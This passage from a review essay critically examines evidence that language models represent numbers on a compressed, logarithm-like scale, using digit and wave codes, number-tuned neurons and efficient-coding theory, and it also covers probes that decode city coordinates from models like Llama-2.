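Every index is far below 10, so the positions are compressed, but they are not consistently logarithmic. In Pythia, the step from about 100 to about 1,000 is around half the step from about 10 to about 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers are barely in order, so its index is hard to interpret.

The letter strings raise a more serious problem, because Pythia and Mistral put them in order almost as well as numbers even though the strings have no magnitude. Like numbers, however, the strings have length. The group 1–20 contains nine one-digit and eleven two-digit numbers, so its mean digit count is (9 × 1 + 11 × 2)/20 = 1.55. The means for 81–120 and 981–1020 are 2.525 and 3.525. If a model represented only the number of digits, the steps between its groups would be 0.975 and 1.000, and the index would be 1.000/0.975, or about 1.03. Its order score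 would be about 0.95, because most of the numbers it fails to separate are close together in the ranking. A code for length alone would therefore look like an almost perfect logarithmic number line, with scores very close to Mistral's.

AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that numbers differ from letter strings because a single direction captures 31% to 60% of the variation among numbers, compared with 16% to 24% among letter strings. But the reason could simply be that length stands out more in numbers than in letter strings.

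The letter strings look even more like numbers with the second method, partial least squares. It finds a direction that predicts a target, which is the number itself or, for a letter string, its value when read as a number in base 26. The order scores for letter strings were between 0.81 and 0.93 in all six models. The index for letter strings was between 0.88 and 1.62, closer to logarithmic than most of the models' indices for numbers, which ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Mistral's index for numbers was 1.05 with the first method and 14.87 with the second (in different layers), so the index depends on how one looks for the line as well as on the model.

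### What linear probes recover

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) used linear probes to predict log₂ of each number, because numbers of 2 to 10 digits vary too widely for an ordinary regression. "Linearly" in the title refers only to the type of probe. The study didn't test whether an even scale fits better than a logarithmic one, though later papers have cited it as evidence against a logarithmic scale.

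The probes, fitted to two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B as they read addition problems, had very high R² values at every layer. Length is a problem here too, because a probe that uses only the number of digits will reach an R² of about 0.99 if the numbers are spread evenly within each length. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions formed horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they followed the actual values closely, which length alone cannot explain. Still, the probe's predictions were within 1% of the right number no more than half the time at any layer.

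In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues also took the direction that a probe had learned for the answer and added it to the residual stream in six middle layers. The model then gave a larger answer in 73% of cases, far more often than in a control. This is evidence that the model uses information along that direction when it adds numbers, although the researchers counted any larger answer as a success.

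If a model places numbers written in different notations on a shared scale, that scale is harder to attribute to the length of the written number. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes on ordinary numerals such as 580 and on scientific notation such as 5.7 × 10². In Mistral-7B, a single probe trained on both notations recovered the numbers with a median error of about 2.3% on artificial prompts and about 19% on text from scientific papers. A probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, with R² values of 0.34 and 0.56. The shared scale may therefore not be the main way the model represents numbers in either notation, even though a probe trained on both can find it.

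The models made little use of this information. A second kind of probe identified the larger of two numbers written in different notations with at least 93% accuracy in all seven open models. When asked which number was larger, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. GPT-4.1, a larger closed model, got 94% right. Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models on the task, which raised their average accuracy to 91.6%. Accuracy reached 94.8% when the training also rewarded activations from which a probe could identify the larger number.

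### Digits, waves and strings

Models' arithmetic mistakes suggest that they don't represent numbers along a line. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the rest right. They also asked it to compare numbers that differed in only one digit. Under the distance effect, accuracy should be lowest when only the last digit differs, as in 121 and 122. But the model was least accurate when the hundreds differed, at 92%, compared with 94% for the last digit and 97% for the tens.

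Levy and Geva propose that the model represents each digit separately, as a point on a circle, much like the hours on a clock face:

digit t → (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10)

Probes were trained to find a circle for each digit position in base 10, with 9 next to 0. On numbers not used in training, they got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Probes for other bases mostly scored below 20%, except for base 5 at around 70%, and a probe for the whole number at once almost never got it right.

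Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses these circles by rotating one digit half a turn, which should change it by 5. Rotating the tens digit in "375 + 0 =", for example, should make the answer 325. The rotations produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and a number close to it in about half. A comparable intervention on a single linear scale was exact less than 1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues had already found similar independence between digits. When they replaced the activation at the 7 in "5678" with one from "9999", the model's answer to 5678 + 1234 went from 6,912 to 6,932, as though only the 7 had become a 9.

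The circles may be part of a larger set of waves. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, a 2025 paper, decoded numbers almost perfectly from the input embeddings of several open models by assuming that each number n appears as a set of values such as sin(fn) at different frequencies f. A fast wave that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit, and slower waves give the rough position. One model the paper tested, OLMo 2 32B, did not fit the pattern. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the approach to the inner layers of six models and to ordinary sentences. Their probes usually identified unseen numbers below 1,000 with more than 80% accuracy. The same 63 frequencies were the strongest in the input embeddings of all eight models they compared.

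Waves like these can't produce a compressed scale on their own. If each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine, the squared distance between n and m at that frequency is 2 − 2cos(f(n − m)), which depends only on the difference between the numbers. So 10 and 20 would be as far apart as 510 and 520. If the models have both waves and a logarithmic arrangement, their activations must contain at least two kinds of information about number. This is quite possible, because a probe can pick out a small part of the activation, whereas an analysis of overall distances mostly reflects whatever varies most.

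Numerals are also strings of characters. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to explain the ratings with a distance based on logarithms and with edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. On average, the logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Replacing the logarithmic scale with an evenly spaced one lowered the combined figure to 57%. This is good evidence that the models' judgments reflect a compressed number line, though spelling also influences them substantially. Telling the models to treat the numerals as integers reduced that influence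 but did not remove it.

The mixture can cause mistakes in practice. Marjieh and colleagues asked the models to choose between test tubes with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million when they needed 785. The closer value is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. On problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 11%, while GPT-4o almost never did.

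The scale seems to have breaks where numerals get longer. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on the numbers around 10 and around 100. The logarithmic distance between two numbers predicted the distance between their activations better when a fixed amount was added for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. At 10, crossing the boundary explained a further 5% to 27% of the variation, depending on the model. Llama 3 showed the break even though its tokenizer gives 9 and 10 one token each, so the break doesn't require a change in the number of tokens.

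The break at 100 was much larger. For numbers between 70 and 130, logarithmic distance alone had a rank correlation of at most 0.14 to 0.44 with the models' distances, and adding the boundary term raised this to between 0.32 and 0.68. The same analysis found no break at 15 and almost none at 150, so the breaks seem to come from the change in the number of digits. The way numbers are written also affects people. Cacioli cites a 1981 experiment in which people's response times for two-digit numbers jumped at the boundaries between decades. A break is therefore a departure from a smooth logarithmic line, but it does not by itself distinguish a model from a person.

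### A preregistered test

Another study by the same researcher, published in March 2026, set out to resolve the disagreement. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, registered the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting data. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They read sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to a year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. For each layer, the study used representational similarity analysis to test three predictions of the distances between activations:

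- even spacing: |n₁ − n₂|
- a logarithmic scale: |log n₁ − log n₂|
- a power law: |n₁^b − n₂^b|, with b fitted to the data

The logarithmic prediction fit better than even spacing in both models, for numbers, durations and distances, at all 16 layers in the later half of each network, which the study calls primary layers. For numbers in Llama, its rank correlation with the model's distances was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. The pattern was equally strong in Llama's base version, so it must come from the original training on text. Cacioli later added Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which showed the same pattern with a weaker fit.

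This is the best evidence so far that the scale is compressed. It is weaker evidence that the compression is logarithmic, because even spacing is easy to outperform over a range from 1 to 1,000. Even spacing implies, for instance, that 1 and 2 are as close as 999 and 1,000. The power law is a stronger test, since its prediction is even spacing when b is 1 and approaches a logarithmic scale as b approaches 0. For numbers, b was about 0.01. For durations, however, a power law fitted better than the logarithm at 9 of Llama's 16 layers. Cacioli also notes that other smooth forms of compression would produce similar correlations. The registered plan included a search for waves only if all three predictions fitted badly, which never happened, so the study doesn't count against the wave accounts.

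Cacioli does answer the objection about length. The logarithm of the number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances that remained after accounting for digit count, while digit count explained only 8% to 15% of what remained after accounting for the logarithm. A code for length alone would have given the opposite result, since it would put 20 and 90 in the same place. Digit count accounts for about 86% of the variation in the logarithms of these 26 numbers, so separating the two predictors depends mainly on differences between numbers of equal length, which are the right comparisons for this question. Cacioli planned but did not run a test with numbers written as words, which would have shown how much the result depends on the digits.

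#### A human-range Weber fraction

The behavioural test asked which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", represented the larger quantity. Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy increased with the ratio of the two quantities. Cacioli calculated a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that the paper gives for people, although the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's fraction was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its answers better than the ratio did. Cacioli counted the hypothesis as unsupported because the registered criterion required both Llama and Mistral to pass. Qwen's fraction was 0.18, but its interval ran from 0.04 to 1.53.

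Llama's fraction looks human, but its accuracy depended far less on the ratio between the quantities than a person's would. A person who needs a difference of 20% to be right three-quarters of the time, and whose errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, would score about 57% when the quantities differ by 5% and almost 100% when one is three times the other. Llama scored 75.2% on the first kind of pair and 89.2% on the second. Some of its errors probably came from working out what the expressions meant. With ordinary digits, it was right 99.9% of the time and showed no ratio effect.

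Mistral's poor result may be weak evidence of how it represents number. It scored exactly 50% on pairs of ordinary digits in this experiment, apparently because it kept choosing the same option. The paper concludes that Mistral lacks a working link between magnitude and comparison, but the wording or layout of the prompt is a more likely explanation. Both models scored at least 97% on digit comparisons in another part of the same study, and the same version of Mistral scored at least 99.9% in Cacioli's study of boundaries.

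Both models also performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though their activations for these quantities were arranged logarithmically. Cacioli takes this as a sign that such an arrangement does not guarantee competence. However, the questions mixed units, so the models might have had to compare 200 days with one year, and they could have failed because they converted units poorly. The registered plan called for a single-unit version if the models represented the same quantity differently when it was given in different units. The models met this condition, but Cacioli did not run that version.

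#### Early and late layers

Cacioli tested whether the models use the scale by fitting a probe for the logarithm of the number, adding its direction to the residual stream, and measuring the change in the probability of each answer. The registered version failed because it used digit comparisons that the models already got almost entirely right. An exploratory version used the harder expressions. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is weaker, adding the direction changed the probability by 0.028, about four times as much as random directions did (0.007). At layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the effect was only 1.22 times that of random directions.

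The paper gives two sizes for the effect at layer 23. Its table has 0.001, while the text has 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. The ratio doesn't show which is right, because 0.011/0.009 and 0.0011/0.0009 are both 1.22. The effect was about 4% as large as at layer 5 if the table is right, and about 40% as large if the text is right. Either way, the magnitude direction had little more effect at layer 23 than a random one. In Mistral, the effect also fell, from 0.011 at layer 13 to 0.001 at layer 22, but its ratio to the effect of random directions fell much less, from 2.9 to 2.3.

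Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest scale are not the ones that do the comparing, but the weak late effect could have other causes. If the table is right, random directions also lost most of their influence by layer 23, so the model may simply have become less sensitive to pushes of that size. The position of the push could also matter, because Zhu and colleagues found that changing the activations at the number tokens affected Mistral's sums mainly before layer 14, while changes at the last token of the prompt mattered after layer 20. A late push at the number tokens would come after the model had already used them. The direction is also somewhat uncertain, because the probe had 4,096 weights to fit only 26 numbers, and it fitted them perfectly at every layer. The early effect is evidence that magnitude plays a part in the comparison, but the late result is only weak evidence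 that the clearest part of the scale plays none.

### Calendar years

Years offer a related test in which every numeral has four digits. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. For a given gap between two years, the larger models rated the pair as more similar the further it was from roughly the present, in either direction. In most models, a logarithmic scale measured outwards from 2025 predicted the ratings better than an ordinary logarithmic scale or edit distance. When the prompt called the same numerals "numbers" instead of "years", the ordinary logarithmic scale was the best predictor for most models. This suggests that the compression of distant years depends on what the numeral means as well as how it is written. The exact centre is less certain, because Li and colleagues set it at 2025 after trying to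 estimate it from the data and getting results they could not interpret. A separate method found a fairly clear centre in only five of the models, between 2010 and 2024.

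## Neurons tuned to number, and why the number scale is compressed

Most evidence for a number line in language models comes from whole patterns of activations. Neuroscientists have also found single cells that respond to number, and Wu and colleagues looked for similar neurons in all 17 models they audited.

### Number neurons in brains

A number neuron responds most strongly to its preferred number of items and less strongly to numbers further from it. Andreas Nieder and other researchers recorded such cells in monkeys looking at clouds of dots. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes them in monkeys, crows and people. In all three, cells that prefer larger numbers respond to a wider range of numbers, so large numbers are harder to tell apart, consistent with Weber's law.

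The activity of other neurons only rises or only falls as the number grows, with no peak at a preferred number. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found cells in monkey parietal cortex with graded responses to between 2 and 32 items. They suggest that these monotonic cells act like a running total and supply the input to number neurons. The two types can therefore coexist, although a 2026 review, *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, reports growing evidence for number neurons in particular.

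Language models process numerals, not dots, and human neurons respond differently to the two. Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of nine patients who were doing sums with the numbers 1 to 5. About 16% of the neurons responded selectively to the number of dots, but only 3% to numerals, when chance alone would produce 1%. Only six neurons did both. The dot neurons responded less the further a number was from their preferred one, while the numeral neurons responded to one numeral and much less to all the others, almost regardless of distance. A model neuron with a broad peak over written numbers would look more like a human dot neuron than a human numeral neuron.

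### Number-tuned units in untrained networks

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained an image network to name the objects in photographs, then showed it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots. In the final layer they analysed, 9.6% of the 37,632 units responded to the number of dots and showed no detectable effect of the dots' size, shape or density. These units' response curves closely resembled those of neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex.

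Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to a network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed. The original study had used seven pictures per condition. When Zhang and Wu used more, the share fell rapidly in both this network and the trained one, reaching zero in the trained network at 80 pictures per condition. They concluded that the number-tuned units were an artefact of using too few pictures.

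The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems. To pass the test, a unit must show a significant effect of number and no significant effect of the dots' appearance. With enough pictures, even a tiny effect of appearance becomes significant, so a unit that responds mainly to number will eventually fail. The decline shows that no unit was completely unaffected by appearance, which is a much stricter standard than responding mainly to number.

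In 2021, Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, presented number-tuned units in untrained networks as a discovery. In an early version of the work, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), the units followed Weber's law and let the network compare numbers even when the total area of the dots was misleading. The units' responses peaked at particular numbers because they combined signals from earlier layers, some rising and some falling as the number increased.

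Training still affects how networks encode number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that preferred numbers in an untrained network clustered at the two ends of the range, unlike those of real neurons. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that the coding of number in realistic scenes depended on training. But a brain-like response curve does not by itself show that a network has learned anything about number.

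The lesson applies less directly to language models. A picture with more dots usually has more edges, so even a network with random weights receives a signal that grows with number. The numerals 17 and 18 have no such physical relation, so an untrained language model has little to work with beyond the digits themselves. Running the same search on language models with random weights would be an easy way to check this, but the audit did not include that control.

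### How the ranking rule decides the shape

Wu and colleagues gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40, and recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the number. They first ranked neurons by the linear correlation between activation and n. The best neuron's correlation on held-out numbers ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across models, and all the top neurons were monotonic.

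The ranking rule makes that second result inevitable. Imagine a neuron with a broad peak at 20:

activation = 1 − ((n − 20)/20)²

The neuron's activation rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 1 at n = 20, then falls to 0 at n = 40. The rise and fall almost cancel, so its correlation with n is only −0.10, even though its activation depends only on n. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with n would place it below a great many noisy neurons whose activation happens to increase with n.

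The team therefore ranked neurons again by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activation on held-out numbers, and examined the top 30. They counted a neuron as peaked if the quadratic explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line did, and if the curve's turning point, a maximum, lay between 5 and 36. Applying this rule to five made-up, noise-free neurons shows what it can and can't detect:

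| Made-up neuron | Explained by a line | Explained by a quadratic | Counts as peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 1 to 40 | 100% | 100% | No |
| Rises with the logarithm of n | 83% | 95% | No |
| Rises evenly to 15, then stays flat | 64% | 95% | Yes |
| Broad peak at 20, as above | 1% | 100% | Yes |
| Narrow peak at 20 (standard deviation 3) | 0% | 39% | Yes |

The third neuron's response never falls, but the rule counts it as peaked because a quadratic that bends over fits it better than a line. The logarithmic neuron comes close to being counted as peaked too. Some of the audit's peaked neurons could therefore be monotonic neurons that level off, which is plausible if the models' number scale is compressed. The rule also ranks narrow peaks low, so it would tend to miss neurons that resemble the human cells for numerals. The paper plots a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near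 18, so at least one of the peaked neurons is genuine.

With the new ranking, Wu and colleagues found hundreds to thousands of peaked neurons in every model, but how many reached the top 30 depended on the family:

| Family | Models | Peaked, of the top 30 | Digit–word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
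| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

The last column reports a test of whether the neurons respond to the number or to particular digits. For the peaked neurons found with digits, the team reran the same sentences with the numbers spelled out and correlated each neuron's two response curves. A neuron that detected only the token "17" would not be expected to respond to "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was 0.59 to 0.70, and 73% to 83% of the peaked neurons had a correlation above 0.5.

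Those figures are less impressive given that randomly chosen neurons in the same models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. The random neurons' correlations may be partly due to structure that digits and number words share. For example, "21" and "31" end alike, as do "twenty-one" and "thirty-one", so a neuron that responded only to the ending would have similar curves in both formats. The gap between the peaked and random neurons is large in Phi but modest in Ministral-8B. The test supports some tuning to number beyond the digits, but less than a correlation of 0.7 suggests.

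Most of the Qwen models had correlations below 0.55, so their peaked neurons seem more tied to the written form. The reason is unclear. All seven Qwen models were base models, while most of the others were further trained to follow instructions. This difference is probably not the whole explanation, because 27% of the top 30 neurons were peaked in Phi-4, which the audit also lists as a base model. Wu and colleagues did not silence or activate any of the number neurons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models use them.

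### Why common numbers should get more room

The leading explanation for the compressed scale is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited precision should devote most of it to its most frequent inputs. Cacioli traces support for this idea to a 1981 study of light-sensitive cells in flies. Wu and colleagues derive what efficient coding implies for number.

Suppose a model represents each number n as a position φ(n) on a line from 0 to 1, and that later layers read the position with a fixed amount of noise σ. Where the line is steep, neighbouring numbers are far apart and easy to distinguish. The number of distinguishable levels near n is proportional to φ′(n)/σ, where φ′ is the slope. If training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to how often they occur, p(n), the best scale maximises

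∫ p(n) log(φ′(n)/σ) dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1

The constraint says that the line has a fixed length, so a steeper slope in one place requires a shallower slope elsewhere. Adding a little slope at n improves the score at a rate of p(n)/φ′(n). If this rate were higher at 5 than at 500, the model could gain by taking slope from around 500 and adding it around 5. At the best scale no such exchange helps, so the rate must be the same everywhere:

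φ′(n) ∝ p(n)

The position of n is then the share of all number mentions that are n or smaller. If the frequency of n is proportional to 1/n, the position rises at a rate proportional to 1/n, so it grows logarithmically. Numbers from 1 to 10 would occur about as often in total as numbers from 10 to 100, so the two ranges would take up about equal lengths of the number line.

The best position always rises with n, but individual neurons need not be monotonic. Several neurons that peak at different numbers can together indicate a position on the line, as number neurons seem to do in brains. The audit's mixture of peaked and monotonic neurons is therefore consistent with the derivation.

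### The measured frequencies predict less compression

Cacioli counted 6.0 million mentions of the integers 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequencies fell as n^(−0.77), somewhat more slowly than 1/n. A slope proportional to n^(−0.77) gives a scale proportional to n^0.23, but the power that Cacioli fitted to the models' activations was about 0.01. The difference is easiest to see in the length of each tenfold step, relative to the first:

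| Scale | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, n^0.23 | 1 | 1.70 | 2.88 |
| Fitted, n^0.01 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The index that AlQuabeh and colleagues calculated for six other models measures the same step-to-step growth. With their first method, it ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, below the predicted 1.70, so those scales were also more compressed than predicted.

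Cacioli argues that any frequency exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression. That doesn't follow from the derivation above, where an exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root scale. Cacioli also suggests that the models compress more than people because they have no metabolic constraints, or because numbers share space with everything else the model represents. But in the derivation, the amount of noise affects only how many numbers the model can distinguish, not the shape of the best scale, so a tighter or looser limit on precision would not change 0.23 to 0.01.

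The derivation assumes that training rewards distinguishable levels, but a different measure of success could give a more compressed scale. If training instead penalised the squared relative error, so that mistaking 100 for 110 was as bad as mistaking 10 for 11, the same method would give a slope proportional to (p(n)/n²)^(1/3). The predicted power would fall to a third of its original value, or about 0.08.

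The assumption of constant noise is also doubtful. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured how much the activations for a given number vary in three models, and found that they vary less for larger numbers. Along the main number direction, the variation fell roughly as n^(−0.17) to n^(−0.42). If this variation acts as noise that depends on the position along the line, the best slope is proportional to the frequency times the noise. The predicted power would then lie between 0.06 and −0.19, a range that includes 0.01. But a model's activations are the same every time it processes the same text, so the variation must come from differences in context, which may not act as noise for later layers.

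The gap may also come from the measurements. The web documents are only a stand-in for the much larger collections that developers used to train Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The fitted power is also suspicious because it was 0.01 for three quite different models, which could happen if 0.01 was the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. With so many possible corrections, the near-logarithmic scale is compatible with efficient coding but doesn't confirm it.

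### Other ways to get a logarithm

A model might place numbers on a logarithmic scale simply because it represents how common each numeral is. If frequency is proportional to n^(−0.77), then

log p(n) = constant − 0.77 log n

Distances in log frequency would then be proportional to distances in log magnitude. To test whether frequency alone could explain the number scale, Cacioli chose 26 nouns whose frequencies roughly matched those of the numbers. Distances between the nouns correlated much more strongly with their meanings (0.41 to 0.66) than with their frequencies (0.04 to 0.17). This makes a pure frequency scale unlikely, although models may treat numerals differently from nouns. A more direct test would compare round numbers with their neighbours, since 100 is probably far more common than 97 but almost equal to it in size.

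Compression can also arise without text. The KAIST team's untrained image networks followed Weber's law although they had learned no frequencies. Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, trained a network to count up to five letters in a picture, and it developed number codes bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, like those in monkey parietal cortex. Text frequencies can't explain either case, so a compressed scale in a language model is not by itself evidence that text frequencies produced it.

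Comparing models trained on different text is a better test of the role of frequency. In the 2026 workshop paper *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often the integers from 0 to 10,000 appear in four training collections, then measured the number line in nine base models trained on them. Models whose training text contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed scales, as efficient coding predicts, and were better at comparing numbers.

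The nine models were trained on only four collections, and models trained on the same collection share a frequency exponent, so they provide fewer than nine independent cases. With four collections, even a perfect match between the order of the exponents and the order of the scales would occur by chance one time in 24. The collections probably also differ in how much code, mathematics and tabular data they contain, and any of these differences could affect both the number line and the ability to compare numbers. Awad and colleagues and Cacioli both describe their evidence as correlational.

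None of these studies altered how often each number appears in a language model's training text, so they can't show that frequency causes the compression. Researchers could test this by training the same small model several times on text that differs only in those frequencies. The derivation predicts an even scale if all numbers are equally common, and a scale that gives large numbers the most room if they are the most common.

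## Maps of the world decoded from place names

Researchers can recover a city's approximate latitude and longitude from a language model that has just read the city's name, and some describe the result as a map of the world. It is much less clear that models have maps in the sense psychologists mean when they study animals.

### Tolman's cognitive maps

The psychologist Edward Tolman made the term famous with a 1948 article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". In one experiment he described, rats learned a roundabout route from a circular table to a box of food. The experimenters then blocked the route and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. Rats that had learned only a sequence of turns would have no reason to head towards the food, but 36% of the rats chose the path that pointed almost directly at the food's old location, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Several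 later teams did not find such a clear preference, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the article was part of a debate among behaviourists, although later psychologists took it for a break with behaviourism.

A cognitive map is a representation of how places or states are connected that supports routes and inferences beyond those experienced. An animal with one can detour around a blocked path or take a shortcut it has never tried. Coordinates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a cognitive map. A passenger can use a subway diagram to plan a way around a closed station, even though the diagram distorts distances and directions. A table of latitudes and longitudes gives exact positions but doesn't help a traveller who can't calculate with them. When a probe recovers a city's coordinates from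 a model's activations, the probe computes them, and the model may never perform a similar computation itself.

### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six large sets of names, three of places and three of people, works and events with known dates. They ran each name through Llama-2, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted ridge probes to predict the coordinates or date. These are the scores on held-out names at 60% of the model's depth:

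| Names | Number | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

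Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely improved them. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2, which the researchers attributed to Pythia's smaller training set (300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion).

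Gurnee and Tegmark identified the main weakness of this result themselves. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, active whenever a place lies in that country, and that these directions contain no information about where the countries are. A probe could still predict latitude by giving each direction a suitable weight:

predicted latitude = 47 × (in France) + 62 × (in Norway) − 30 × (in Australia) + …

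In this case the probe has learned geography from the coordinates in its training data, while the model has only sorted places by country.

To test this, the researchers left a whole country out of the probe's training data and then used the probe to predict where its places were. Each place's error score was the share of predictions for other places that landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. Leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16 in Llama-2-70B. For New York, leaving out a whole borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Unrelated country labels alone would not be expected to produce this, but the researchers call it weak evidence because a model might also have broader labels.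 For example, a label for "in Scandinavia" would let a probe place Norway roughly after training on places in Sweden.

They concluded that language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim that coordinates alone amount to a world model, and they only conjectured that models use the coordinates in a larger causal model of the world.

### The replication in 17 models

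Wu and colleagues fitted probes to 45 cities in each of 17 models. The R² for held-out cities was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and near zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. They describe the map as the only one of the four phenomena they audited to be consistent across all the models.

Model size made no obvious difference. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, while the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.58 and 0.45. With only 45 cities, these differences could easily be noise. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are better evidence because they cover thousands of places, and there the larger models did better.

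Wu and colleagues attribute the map's consistency to the simplicity of the test. The test doesn't require choosing a steering strength or searching for the best neuron, so the errors that undermined some of their other results could not occur. This is a good reason to believe the coordinates can be decoded, but it doesn't explain why. The shuffled-label control doesn't explain why either, because decoding would score well above that control whether the model represented a map, country labels or regional vocabulary.

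Untrained networks are a harder control. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovered the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections from a trained model with an R² of 0.99. The same architecture with random weights still gave 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude. These scores can't be compared directly with the audit's because they come from a different kind of model.

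### The same places with static embeddings

Barenholtz tested the word-association explanation directly by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis on the same places and historical figures, replacing Llama-2's activations with the average of each name's static word embeddings. This gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embeddings. Word associations can therefore predict about half of the variation in the places' locations.

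Some of the associations are easy to recognise. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", and those of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". None of these words gives a location, but many words' similarity to a place's name correlated with the place's latitude or longitude, at up to 0.45.

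Llama-2-7B still did much better, scoring 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death when Barenholtz repeated the original probes. Most of the improvement comes from the layers above the input embeddings. Llama-2 has to piece a name together from several tokens, and averaging the input embeddings of those tokens gave only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static embeddings.

#### Finding the right country

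To find out what the improvement consists of, Barenholtz calculated how accurate it would be to guess the average position of each place's country. The R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A model that encoded only each place's country could therefore outscore Llama-2-70B.

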